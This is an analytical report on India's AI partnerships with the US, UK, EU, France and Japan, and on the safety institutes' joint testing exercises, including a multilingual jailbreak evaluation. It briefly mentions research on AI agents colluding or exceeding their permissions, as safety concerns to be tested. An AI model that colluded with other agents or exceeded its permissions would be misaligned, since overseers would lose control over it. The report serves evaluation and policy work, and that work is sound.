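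The infrastructure pillar covers energy, critical minerals, semiconductors, worker training, and joint research and development. The third pillar is meant to increase cross-border venture capital and industrial partnerships. The two sides also want to enable investment in data centres, cooperate on access to advanced processors and develop AI models and applications together.

Some of this could indirectly help safety testers, who need processors to run models. But as far as the public record shows, India's safety institute had a greater shortage of testers than of chips.

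NDTV's account does not mention joint evaluation, safety institutes or research on dangerous capabilities. The official text may refer to one of them, but probably not prominently, because NDTV summarised all three pillars at some length.

In the text, the governments said the greatest risk to democratic societies was failing to lead in AI, rather than AI's rapid advance, and that they wanted to move "beyond the paralysis of fear". A government that holds this view may still want to test models, since customers are more likely to buy systems they trust, but it is unlikely to make testing central to an agreement with a partner.

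### How Washington's priorities changed

The emphasis had clearly changed since 2023, when the Biden administration signed a statement that mentioned AI's significant risks and the need to reduce discrimination. The statement that the Trump administration signed three years later warned mainly against moving too slowly.

The change was less complete than those two statements suggest. Trustworthy AI dropped off the agenda, but chips and computing were on it throughout. The first iCET fact sheet already had a long passage on semiconductor supply chains and an item on exporting supercomputers to India. Both administrations also said democracies should shape the technology.

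Trustworthy AI dropped out early, while Biden was still president, so Trump's return cannot explain its first disappearance. The second iCET meeting, in June 2024, produced no item on the subject, and the technology section of the September fact sheet did not restore it. American officials may have started to pursue the subject elsewhere. The month before the iCET meeting, the United States had joined the Seoul statement on linking AI safety institutes, which India did not sign. Alternatively, the promise may have lapsed because nobody was responsible for it. The fact sheets are consistent with both explanations.

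India also signed the 2026 text, and NDTV describes the partnership as reflecting the views of both Modi and Trump, so Washington does not seem to have imposed the new emphasis.

### Working groups and a Quad pledge in November 2026

Security returned to the agenda in November 2026. The San Francisco Declaration is dated 15 November, and a proposal the same month called for five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. This was the closest the two countries had come to a dedicated channel for technical safety work since the 2023 benchmarks promise.

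The group's work will depend on what it takes "security" to mean. It might focus on preventing model theft or chip smuggling, which would protect the owner's property more than the public. It might instead help power companies defend against AI-enabled hacking, or test how well a new model can carry out a cyberattack, which would be a joint evaluation of a dangerous capability. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, would be a plausible member.

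Two weeks after the declaration, it was far too early to expect a test report from the group. The first useful signs would be a published list of members and a task with a deadline.

The same month, the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) pledged more than $85 million for AI infrastructure, over eight times what NSF and MeitY together committed to their 12 research projects in 2024. A sum of money is easier to check than a promise to cooperate, but this one would count towards safety only if the partners spent some of it on, for example, secure computers on which their institutes could test models.

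### The missing link with the American testing body

The natural American partner for such tests is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. An agreement could give Indian evaluators access to American testing methods and give CAISI help with languages and conditions its staff know less well.

No agreement between India and CAISI, or its predecessor, appears in the June 2024 fact sheet, the technology section of the September 2024 one, or NDTV's account of the 2026 partnership. The official texts are the stronger evidence because they record much smaller steps. In September 2024, PMIndia reported that the two countries had begun the process of posting India's first liaison officer to US Special Operations Command. Leaders who announced one officer's posting would probably have mentioned an agreement between their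 AI testing bodies. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is weaker because it comes from press reports, and staff at the two institutes may have spoken or compared methods in private.

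## The United Kingdom: the Technology Security Initiative

The United Kingdom began discussing an AI partnership with India on 3 November 2023, the day after its Bletchley Park summit ended, when British and Indian experts from universities and companies met at the Royal Society in London. The meeting's aims included work on "a potential UK-India partnership" on responsible and trustworthy AI, according to *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023). The two governments announced a wider agreement in July 2024. By the start of December 2026, it had led to funded research on telecoms and minerals. In AI, it had led to a conference, a joint centre with no published host or budget, and a set of company pilots that had only just been announced.

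### What the governments promised in July 2024

India and the United Kingdom launched the Technology Security Initiative (TSI) on 24 July 2024, while David Lammy, then the British foreign secretary, was in New Delhi. It covers telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and health technology, and advanced materials. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the initiative aims to secure "moonshot" projects in these fields.

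The UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024) sets out the AI promises. The governments said they would work towards "safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI" and would:

- hold joint challenges in detecting bias, create a platform for developing and testing ways to reduce it, and co-host a conference on the subject
- work towards a joint Centre for Responsible AI, using recommendations from IIT Madras, the Indian Institute of Science, and the universities of Southampton and Oxford
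- promote cooperation between British centres such as the Alan Turing Institute, which does research on AI, and Indian institutions
- commission a group of experts to report on areas for joint work
- set up a way to exchange policy on uses of AI, and explore sharing knowledge about models and data governance
- arrange trade missions and work more closely in international forums

The promises on bias come closest to technical safety cooperation. A shared platform could have given both countries tools and test results, though only for safety in the broad sense. The governments welcomed the outcomes of the Bletchley summit, but none of their AI promises mentioned dangerous capabilities, loss of control or the British institute that was already testing models.

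The two countries' national security advisers coordinate the TSI and choose its priorities, and their deputies are supposed to review progress every six months. Four reviews should have taken place by July 2026, but the governments never promised to publish them. MeitY and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) handle the AI work through an existing dialogue. The AI promises therefore had a responsible ministry on each side, unlike the American promise on benchmarks, but they had no budget and, in most cases, no deadline.

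### The first-anniversary record

The fullest public account of progress is a joint statement from 24 July 2025, which The Tribune's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative, unveil new plans* (2025) reported in detail. In telecoms, the governments listed a £7 million joint research programme. In minerals, they said a supply chain observatory had completed its first phase and would receive £1.8 million for a second, to fund digital infrastructure and a satellite campus in Dhanbad. The AI milestone was the first UK-India Conference on AI, held in Bengaluru in February 2025, which the governments said had advanced responsible AI development.

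StratNews Global, in its account of the same statement, adds that the conference "kickstarted a sustained dialogue" on using AI ethically and responsibly. Neither account mentions a paper, a set of recommendations or any follow-up funding from the conference, and none had been made public by the start of December 2026. Five months is a short time to produce a paper, so researchers who met there may have since started working together without having published anything. Showing that the dialogue was "sustained" would take evidence of later meetings.

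The conference may have been a broader version of the one on bias that the governments had promised a year earlier. If so, they kept part of that promise. Neither report of the anniversary statement mentions the bias challenges or the testing platform, and there has been no public record of the challenges or the platform since. Both would have needed outside participants, so the lack of a record means they probably did not happen.

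The £7 million for telecoms in the anniversary statement had already been announced. Tech Monitor's *UK and India launch Technology Security Initiative to boost economic growth* reported it at the launch in 2024. The figure is evidence of funding rather than research results, and only the minerals observatory had completed a stage. Even so, the observatory and the telecoms research were further along than anything reported for AI, and they had started with clearer arrangements. The July 2024 factsheet named the three universities that would lead the observatory and the agencies that would support the telecoms research, but it did not name an organiser for the bias challenges.

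On the day of the anniversary, Narendra Modi and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, called for "accelerated implementation" of the TSI, according to *PM meets PM of the United Kingdom* (2025), from the Indian Prime Minister's Office. Their call covered all seven of the TSI's fields, not AI specifically. That month techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, and the Confederation of Indian Industry published a report on how the governments could implement the TSI.

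### The Joint Centre for AI

In July 2024 the Centre for Responsible AI was still a proposal, and four universities were preparing recommendations for it. A year later, the governments said they aimed to establish a "joint centre for AI" that would promote trusted AI innovations. The new name omitted "responsible", although later descriptions of the centre's work used the word again. *UK-India Tech Ventures* (2025), by the business council UKIBC, links economic growth to AI cooperation under Vision 2035, the plan that the two prime ministers adopted in July 2025.

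In the UK government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025), issued when Starmer visited Mumbai on 9 October, the leaders "expressed happiness at the establishment" of the centre. They said it would advance responsible and trustworthy AI in health, climate, fintech and engineering biology. They did not say where it was, who ran it or how much it would cost. *India, UK boost ties in defence, trade and education during Starmer's visit* (Gandhi, 2025), published the same day, gives the centre one line in a list of outcomes.

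The leaders welcomed the India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre in the same paragraph of their statement. The governments gave more detail about this centre from the start. A day later, they published a separate notice, DSIT's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025), which explains how it would work and names companies that plan to contribute to the research. The table shows how much less the governments had published about the AI centre by the start of December 2026.

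| | Joint Centre for AI | Connectivity and Innovation Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Responsible AI in health, climate, fintech and engineering biology | AI in telecoms, satellite and airborne networks, telecoms cybersecurity |
| Initial funding | No public figure | £24 million over four years |
| Bodies delivering it | None named | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and India's Department of Telecommunications |
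| Companies involved | None named | BT, Ericsson and Nokia |

In February 2026 Lindy Cameron, the British high commissioner, was still citing both centres as ways to build more inclusive AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *India, UK bet on sovereignty to define the AI race*. That December the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) announced a visit to India by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. It described the TSI as the core of the two countries' technology partnership but did not mention the AI centre. A press release about company pilots does not have to list every project, but the visit came 14 months after the centre's "establishment" and would have been a natural time to announce a director or a first project.

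There is no public record that the centre had a host, budget, director or projects by the start of December 2026. When the prime ministers established it, they most likely only agreed that it should exist, much as IndiaAI called its safety institute established before it had a director. The two governments could also be running the centre through existing universities without a separate office, but then some research should carry its name.

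If it does open, its contribution to safety will depend on which projects it chooses. Research into why a diagnostic system misses disease in Indian patients would count as safety work in the broad sense, but using AI to improve flood forecasts would not.

### Links between universities

There is also no public record of a partnership between the Turing Institute and an Indian institution under the TSI, or of the expert group's report. The techUK report is a different document, written by industry associations about the whole initiative, whereas the governments had promised a report specifically on AI. Officials may have received the expert report without publishing it, so its absence is only weak evidence that nobody wrote it. The absence of a partnership announcement is stronger evidence that no partnership was formed, because universities usually advertise them.

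The best-documented cooperation was a separate arrangement between researchers. In September 2024, Responsible Ai UK (RAi UK), a publicly funded research network, and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras held a four-day "sandpit" at Neemrana, a residential workshop in which researchers who may never have met form teams and develop proposals. According to RAi UK's programme (2025), the participants asked how the different populations of India and the UK could drive responsible AI. They spent the first day discussing differences between the countries, the second generating ideas, and the last two drafting and presenting projects.

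Two joint projects won support after a further workshop that November. According to RAi UK's *Research sandpits*, each side pays for its own researchers' time, expenses and travel, including visits to the other country. The arrangement therefore had named institutions, funding and project teams, and longer visits could count as a staff exchange. *Research sandpits* does not give the projects' titles, so it is unclear whether they look for specific harms in AI systems or study responsible AI more generally.

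This wider work has produced a research report, *Responsible AI. To enable flourishing in and by Low- and Middle- Income Countries*, which draws on RAi UK projects with partners in India, Indonesia, Africa and South America. It covers early solutions and their implications for policy. Its published summary does not link it to either of the two sandpit projects, and it offers advice on adopting AI rather than a shared test or tool.

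IIT Madras also has an arrangement with the University of Hull. IIT Madras' *IITM University of Hull partnership collaboration awardees 2024 round* includes an award for visits between researchers to support responsible-AI projects already under way. The document shows that a small staff exchange was approved, but not how long anyone stayed.

The TSI probably does not deserve credit for this university work. The sandpit took place only two months after the TSI's launch, and RAi UK's programme for the event describes it as the network's own work with IIT Madras. The people involved probably overlapped, though, because IIT Madras and Southampton, whose professor Sarvapali Ramchurn heads RAi UK, were among the universities advising on the joint centre.

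### The case for counting responsible AI as safety

British and Indian researchers have a good argument that such projects are safety work, even though they do not test frontier models. At the sandpit, Ramchurn warned that AI could bring new inequalities that people might have anticipated. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, runs a programme meant to make AI systems used in India more accountable and explainable. If a bank's model wrongly rejects loan applicants from one community, or a hospital's model works badly for women, it harms people now, and research can reduce that harm before anyone knows how dangerous future systems will be.

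Officials in both countries also group the ideas together, putting "safe" and "responsible" in the same sentence of the 2024 agreement. In Bengaluru in February 2026, Narayan called for wider use of AI together with strong safety measures and online protection, according to Business Today's *Shared Values, Shared Focus*. Neff also linked the ideas after the Royal Society meeting, arguing that bringing researchers together could help solve the problems of making AI responsible, safe and trustworthy.

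Even Britain's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, covers more than the most extreme risks. Its listed grants include work to stop AI from revealing a person's location from a photograph, and research into whether AI agents might compete or collude in unintended ways.

The argument is strong for safety in the broad sense but does not extend to dangerous capabilities. The United Kingdom funds RAi UK and the AI Security Institute separately, which suggests that the government does not think one can replace the other. "Responsible AI" is also a loose label that can cover governance advice as well as technical work. For example, *UK to unveil AI initiatives for global south* (The New Indian Express, February 2026) reported plans for an observatory to strengthen responsible AI governance across South and South East Asia. It is one of three projects, sharing £58 million, that the UK is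 delivering with Canada. The observatory may help Indian policymakers, but advising them on governance would not be joint technical work.

### The AI Security Institute and Indian partners

By the start of December 2026, there was no public record of an agreement between the AI Security Institute and an Indian body. The United Kingdom signed a memorandum with Australia in 2026, so it was evidently willing to make agreements with new partners. The Indian institute apparently had no director or testers, which may partly explain the lack of an agreement.

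At India House in London in 2026, Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, welcomed India's new institute and said that countries must foster closer work between their AI institutes, Eastern Eye reported. He compared this to sharing intelligence about terrorist threats. He had left office by then and was describing cooperation he hoped for.

Research grants are another route, because a funder can support a foreign team without an agreement between governments. The AI Security Institute's largest documented programme of this kind is the Alignment Project, which funds safety research in the narrow sense, meaning work on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first group of grants went to 60 projects, and total funding reached £27 million. Computer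 Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that British officials announced the money at the AI summit in New Delhi.

The UK government's *The Alignment Project* gives the usual grant size as £50,000 to £1 million and names the funders, including Canada's safety institute, UKRI, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. None of the named funders is Indian. The list of funders does not show whether any of the 60 teams includes researchers at an Indian university, so British funding for an Indian team is possible but unconfirmed. One such grant would be stronger evidence of cooperation on frontier risks than the Bengaluru conference.

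### The company pilots of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, as Narayan arrived in India, the Cabinet Office announced that four British AI developers would try out their products with Indian companies. The developers had won a competition under a new scheme, the UK-India AI Adoption Accelerator.

Three of the pilots are about business efficiency. Exception will work with Infosys to cut costs in regulated industries such as finance, using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision). Vortex IQ and Network Science will each work with HCLTech. One has a tool that finds money a company has earned but failed to collect, and the other connects a firm's internal systems to several AI models. The two governments also launched a competition for British and Indian students to build "practical, responsible AI tools for industry". Applications open in 2027.

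This is commercial cooperation. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan begins India visit with new scheme to bring British AI* describes the accelerator as a British-led programme that helps UK companies show and deploy their products in India. It is closer to the Swedish corridor than to a research partnership but, unlike the corridor, it has specific projects with a named company on each side.

The fourth pilot is closer to safety work. Disseqt AI, which sells tools for checking AI systems, will work with CRED, an Indian fintech company, on new ways to stress-test, monitor and govern AI agents. Learning how an agent fails before letting it handle customers' money would reduce harm in the broad sense. If the companies also measured how often an agent exceeded its permissions, the results could help people studying loss of control.

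However, Disseqt, the supplier, has a commercial interest in showing that its product works, and CRED, the potential customer, may not want to reveal faults in its own systems. The Cabinet Office did not say whether the partners would publish their findings. If they release the test methods and the failures as well as the successes, the pilot could become the first documented AI evaluation from the TSI.

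## The European Union, France and Japan

Of the partners discussed so far, the European Union made India the most explicit promise of joint work on AI testing. In January 2026, EU and Indian leaders adopted an agenda that names the IndiaAI Safety Institute alongside the European AI Office. France's 2025 declaration with India was mainly about norms. Japan's initiative that year listed the most projects and agencies, but few of the projects concerned safety.

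### The European Union: from "explore" to "testing, and evaluation"

The EU and India cooperate on technology through their Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a ministerial forum that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Modi set up in April 2022. At its first meeting, in Brussels in May 2023, the two sides agreed only to "explore" cooperation on trustworthy and responsible AI, according to ANI's *India, EU to coordinate within Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

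The main promise came from the second meeting, in New Delhi on 28 February 2025. *Joint statement on the second meeting of the EU-India Trade and Technology* (2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), records that the European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission "agreed to deepen cooperation", partly by "encouraging an ecosystem of innovation" and exchanging information on open research questions about trustworthy AI. They also agreed to cooperate more on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to pursue joint projects "such as developing tools and frameworks for ethical and responsible AI".

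Each side had a body responsible for the promise, but the promised activities were vague. A tool that detects caste bias in a language model would count as safety work in the broad sense, but the ministers did not name any tools. A written framework on ethics might not count, and exchanging information would not count on its own.

The ministers announced no money for AI, but they agreed on joint research calls worth about €60 million for three other subjects: recycling electric vehicle batteries, marine plastic litter and making hydrogen from waste. The money would come from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and matching Indian contributions. They also reported that Indian experts had visited the EU's e-mobility laboratory in Ispra, Italy, in January 2024 for training on the compatibility of electric vehicles. The TTC could evidently organise funded research and training once officials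 had agreed on a subject.

The AI projects would build on existing joint work in supercomputing, including a project called GANANA. The European Commission's *Key outcomes of the second EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2025) puts its funding at nearly €5 million. According to *Can the EU and India build AI together?* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology leads the project. It links European supercomputing centres with Indian bodies, including the India Meteorological Department, for work on biomedicine, natural hazards, weather and climate. GANANA is substantial joint research, but it is not safety work in either sense, because a better cyclone forecast does not find or reduce harm from AI systems.

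Testing entered the EU's plans that September, when the European Commission's *Joint Communication on a New Strategic EU-India Agenda* (2025), issued with the EU's foreign policy chief, proposed working with the Indian institute "to expand AI safety, testing, and evaluation". EU and Indian leaders adopted an agenda with almost the same sentence in New Delhi on 27 January 2026, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *EU-India Summit (New Delhi, 27 January 2026)* (2026). The agenda also kept the September list of AI subjects, from language models and training datasets to health care and farming.

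The leaders reported no tool, test or exchange between the AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission since the TTC meeting, so on AI the summit mostly repeated earlier plans. India's agreement was new, however, because the September text had been a proposal by the EU alone. According to a footnote, the agenda "creates no financial commitments" and no legally binding obligations. The leaders set no date for a first test, and the Indian institute would have struggled to meet one because MeitY did not advertise for a director until four months later.

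Two other plans from the summit could eventually help safety researchers. The EU and India launched negotiations on exchanging classified information, which testers might need when studying AI-enabled attacks on government systems. Even with such an agreement, testers would still need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model. The leaders also agreed to hold exploratory talks on India joining Horizon Europe. Membership would let Indian researchers take part in its projects, including any on AI safety, on an equal footing with Europeans. This could make a noticeable difference, since only 16% of Indian AI researchers' papers have a foreign co-author, according to CEIAS, the lowest share among the top ten countries for research.

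### Meetings between European and Indian officials

Officials continued to meet. On 31 October 2025, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, and S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, co-chaired a TTC working group in Brussels. The European Commission's *EU-India discuss progress in shared digital priorities* (2025) describes the meeting as a review of progress, and The Tribune reported that the two sides exchanged views on AI governance. Krishnan also took part in a discussion on AI cooperation held the same day by the European think tank ECDPM. ECDPM's *Full-stack ahead* calls the potential for joint innovation and investment "still vastly underexplored".

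The AI Office planned two sessions at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, one about public services and the other about the risks of increasingly powerful AI, according to CADE's *EU AI Office to host two sessions at India AI Impact Summit*. The programme in RICAIP's *Navigating the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) gives 55 minutes to another India–Europe session, on managing risks such as those from autonomous agents. A scientist from the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing was due to close it. All three sessions were discussions and involved no testing.

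The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, launched an office to help Indian workers move to Europe during her trip to the summit, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). The office is starting with information technology workers, so it may help some Indian AI engineers find jobs in Europe, but this is labour migration rather than a staff exchange between two institutes.

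The ministers had agreed in February 2025 to hold the third TTC meeting within a year. They held it on 15 July 2026, more than four months late, according to a briefing by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioners Šefčovič and Zaharieva* refers to moving from dialogue to practical cooperation. The AI safety work the partners could cite was mostly dialogue.

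No public record of a joint test by the AI Office and an Indian body had appeared by that meeting. The AI Office publicises its testing, so this absence is slightly stronger evidence than usual that no joint test took place. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), for example, announced that the Office had helped run cybersecurity evaluations for a joint exercise by the network of safety institutes. The Office therefore had people who could test models, which the Indian institute apparently lacked.

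CEIAS cites an "India-EU joint initiative on explainable and robust AI" as an example of testing AI under supervision before wider use. It does not name the institutions involved, give details of the funding or report any results, so the initiative cannot count as delivered on this evidence. If it has produced a shared method or a test report, it would be the best European case of delivery.

### France: a declaration about norms

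France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to the joint statement published by the Embassy of India, Paris (2025). The day after the summit ended, Modi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, issued a separate declaration on AI.

India and France said they would "seek to ensure" that the norms and standards governing AI reflect democratic values (Lokmat Times, *India and France seek to ensure AI norms "reflect democratic values"*, 2025). Elsewhere in the declaration, they more firmly "commit to ensure" that the technology has positive effects on their economies and societies (ANI, 2025). They also wanted a framework for developing AI that serves the public interest and respects human rights (NewsDrum, *India, France seek to ensure standards governing AI use reflect democratic values*, 2025).

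CEIAS lists the declaration's subjects as industrial partnerships, norms and standards, and research on language models and the social consequences of AI. Some research on social consequences, such as a study of whether hiring software rejects qualified women, could count as safety work in the broad sense. Training a model to write better Hindi and French would be general AI research. CEIAS's summary includes nothing on evaluating models or on dangerous capabilities.

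The declaration gives no budget, and it is hard to hold anyone but the two leaders responsible for it. It refers to a 2023 memorandum on digital technologies, which appears to be MeitY's memorandum with the French economy ministry. If so, the declaration built on an agreement for which India had reported no results.

Two India–France policy roundtables came too early to count as delivery of the declaration. *PM Modi at AI Summit 2025*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, places them in Bengaluru on 25 January and Paris on 10 February, before the leaders issued the declaration. *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, from the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, reports that participants discussed energy-efficient models and that India joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, an initiative led by France with two UN bodies. Reducing AI's electricity use is worthwhile,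 but it does not make a model less biased, harder to misuse or easier to control.

Cybersecurity was a more promising subject. Panwar (2025) wrote in a March commentary that the two countries had launched a roadmap covering AI and cybersecurity and would hold dialogues on cybersecurity and cyberdiplomacy later that year. CERT-In had also co-signed the French cyber risk report in February, which created a link between the two countries' agencies that deal with cyberattacks.

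A year later, Macron returned to India for the New Delhi summit. He and Modi opened the India-France Year of Innovation in Mumbai on 17 February 2026, according to PMINDIA (2026). The two governments thus kept to the timetable in their declaration, but the event's purpose was much wider than AI safety.

In the same month, the France India AI Initiative published *Indo-French Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The white paper has chapters on health care, the car industry and regulation, and France's special envoy for AI, Anne Bouverot, endorsed it. The initiative is part of the Fondation France-Asie, an independent foundation, so neither government can claim the paper as its own work. It also offers recommendations, whereas technical cooperation would produce something like a dataset or a test.

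French and Indian universities may have joint projects that these official and policy documents leave out. Crediting such a project to the declaration would require evidence that it started afterwards and that its funders linked it to the declaration. Its subject would also have to be known to judge whether it was safety work.

### Japan: existing programmes under a new name

Modi and Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, met in Tokyo on 29 August 2025 and issued a joint statement and a "Joint Vision for the Next Decade" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Japan-India Summit Meeting and Working Dinner (Summary)*, 2025). They also launched the Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative to deepen cooperation (Lokmat Times, *PM Modi invites Japanese PM Ishiba for AI Impact Summit in India*, 2025). Four days earlier, MeitY and Japan's economy ministry had signed a memorandum on a wider digital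 partnership (Digital Policy Alert, *Japan-India signed Memorandum of Cooperation on Digital Partnership 2.0*).

The Week (2026) reports that Japan wanted to reduce its reliance on American and Chinese AI systems. *Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative*, a January 2026 fact sheet from Japan's foreign ministry (MOFA), said that cooperation would also help Japanese companies expand into India's growing markets.

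The fact sheet gives far more detail than the European or French texts, and it names a Japanese ministry or agency for each project. The main ones are:

- exchanges of researchers through two programmes, LOTUS and ASPIRE, which involve the Japan Science and Technology Agency
- joint research through schemes including AI-ENGAGE, which also involves the United States and Australia
- data-sharing platforms for urban transport in Delhi and forestry in West Bengal
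- technical support for AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's data-sharing platform
- support for data centres in Maharashtra
- exchanges between universities and companies to encourage cooperation on large language models

The ministry did not say how much funding any of these projects would receive. This matters less than it did for the EU's promise, because several projects use named research programmes, so a team would not have to wait for the governments to create a new one.

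Judging by the fact sheet, none of the six is a safety project. The data platforms could help indirectly. For example, AIKosh could host a collection of harmful requests in Tamil and Japanese for testers in both countries, but someone would have to build it first. The researcher exchanges could also support safety work if a participant chose that subject, and the American TRUST Fellowship might contribute in the same way.

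Safety comes up mainly under governance, where Japan's plans include work through the Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima AI Process, a Japanese-led effort to agree international rules for AI. Its economy ministry would also cooperate on a "trustworthy AI ecosystem". The rule-making work is diplomatic, and the fact sheet does not include any joint evaluation. It does not name Japan's AI Safety Institute or its Indian counterpart, so neither had an assigned role, though their staff could have been in contact anyway.

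The language-model project was also less ambitious than advance reports suggested. Before the Tokyo meeting, Asia News Network's *Japan, India plan to establish AI cooperation framework* said joint research would probably involve developing large language models. By January, the Japanese government promised the "facilitation of projects toward cooperation" in developing them. A networking event could count as facilitation, so even fully keeping this promise might not produce a model.

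The initiative did lead to a new channel between the governments, the Japan–India AI Strategic Dialogue. Amit Shukla of India's foreign ministry and Takahiro Hanada of Japan's co-chaired its first meeting, according to LatestLY. Both work on cyber issues, which would be useful if the countries wanted to study AI-enabled hacking. The Statesman's *India, Japan to intensify cooperation in AI to attain national goals* reports that the meeting "explored avenues" for expanding joint research and for making it easier for AI specialists to move between the countries, although Japan had already named the programmes for such exchanges.

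The initiative continued after Ishiba left office. When his successor, Sanae Takaichi, visited New Delhi in July 2026, the two countries agreed to develop a "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI ecosystem together, The Tribune reported. The leaders also discussed cooperation on AI-enabled cybersecurity, particularly for critical infrastructure, according to The Week. Indian and Japanese testers could, for example, jointly evaluate a dangerous capability by measuring how well a model can break into a simulated power grid. The leaders' discussion falls far short of such a test, but it gives the cyber officials who run the dialogue an obvious first project.

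### Did firmer wording bring better delivery?

The table compares these promises with the joint research calls on batteries, plastic litter and hydrogen. The calls were unrelated to AI but came from the same TTC meeting as the EU's main AI promise.

| Promise | Key words | Money named | Documented by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, trustworthy AI, 2023 | "explore" | None reported | A fuller promise in 2025 |
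| EU, trustworthy AI, 2025 | "agreed to deepen" | None | Meetings and summit sessions |
| EU, other research, 2025 | "agreed on" joint calls | About €60 million | Calls on plastic litter and hydrogen |
| France, 2025 | "seek to ensure", "commit to ensure" | None reported | Opening of the Year of Innovation |
| Japan, 2025 | "aimed at deepening" | None in the fact sheet | First AI Strategic Dialogue |

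Stronger wording did not mean better delivery. The French declaration uses the strongest verb, "commit", but applies it to AI's positive effects on whole economies, which is too broad for any agency to show that it had done its part. Japan's "aimed at deepening" is much weaker, but its foreign ministry followed it within five months with a list of projects and responsible agencies, and the Indian and Japanese governments then held their first dialogue.

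The two EU promises from February 2025, one on calls for plastic litter and hydrogen projects and the other on AI, are the fairest comparison because the same ministers made them on the same day and used "agreed" for both. By September, the Commission was citing the calls as existing cooperation but still describing AI cooperation in the future tense. The calls had subjects, a budget and an established EU programme to run them, none of which the AI promise had.

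A more detailed text might not have produced a joint AI test. Officials may have been able to write precisely about the research calls because they had already arranged the money. The AI Office's arrangement with Singapore suggests that the EU was likewise willing to be specific about testing when its partner was ready. According to EU Reporter, the two sides agreed to address the safety of general-purpose models through measures that included "joint testing and evaluations". Singapore's institute was already working, while the EU's plans with India were for an institute that had yet to hire its director.

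## Joint model testing between national institutes

EU and Indian leaders promised in January 2026 to cooperate on AI testing. By then, the EU had completed two joint testing exercises with eight other governments. All nine belong to an international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies. The network has published test results since November 2024. Its Canadian and Singaporean members have tested models in Telugu and Hindi, but India has not taken part.

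### The pilot exercise of 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. In the weeks before, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had run a pilot to learn whether different countries could get the same result from the same test. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, so they didn't have to negotiate access with its developer.

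The institutes chose three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer, to test whether the model makes something up. MMMLU compares a model's performance across fourteen languages. None of these measures a dangerous capability, and the first two were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones. They accepted this because they were studying the process of joint testing rather than the model.

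Each team recorded its settings, such as how random and how long the model's answers could be. Technical staff met weekly to compare notes. They also used two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to learn how well their tools could work together.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
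| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. A program that cuts the model off too early will mark a problem wrong even if the model was about to solve it. After the teams fixed the code, all three scores were within two points of each other.

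The gap on SQuAD2.0 came from deliberate choices about how to prompt the model. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, while the Americans spent longer refining theirs and had the model reason before answering. The American F1 score was more than nine points above the British one. F1 combines precision (P), the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer that the model gives: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). In a test of hacking skills, a gap like this could lead one government to call a model harmless and another to call it dangerous. The institutes' remedy was to report the range of scores that different prompting methods produced.

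Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had written all the worked examples in English. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

The pilot had a specific activity, three responsible bodies, weekly meetings and published scores, so it counts as delivered.

### Ten languages, then AI agents

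The next exercise focused on languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates it to 10 February 2025. Every member of the network except the United States took part: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the joint testing worked. The participants translated up to 699 English prompts into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore's institute ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin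 and Japanese on their own systems. A third AI model graded every answer, and people who knew the language checked its grades.

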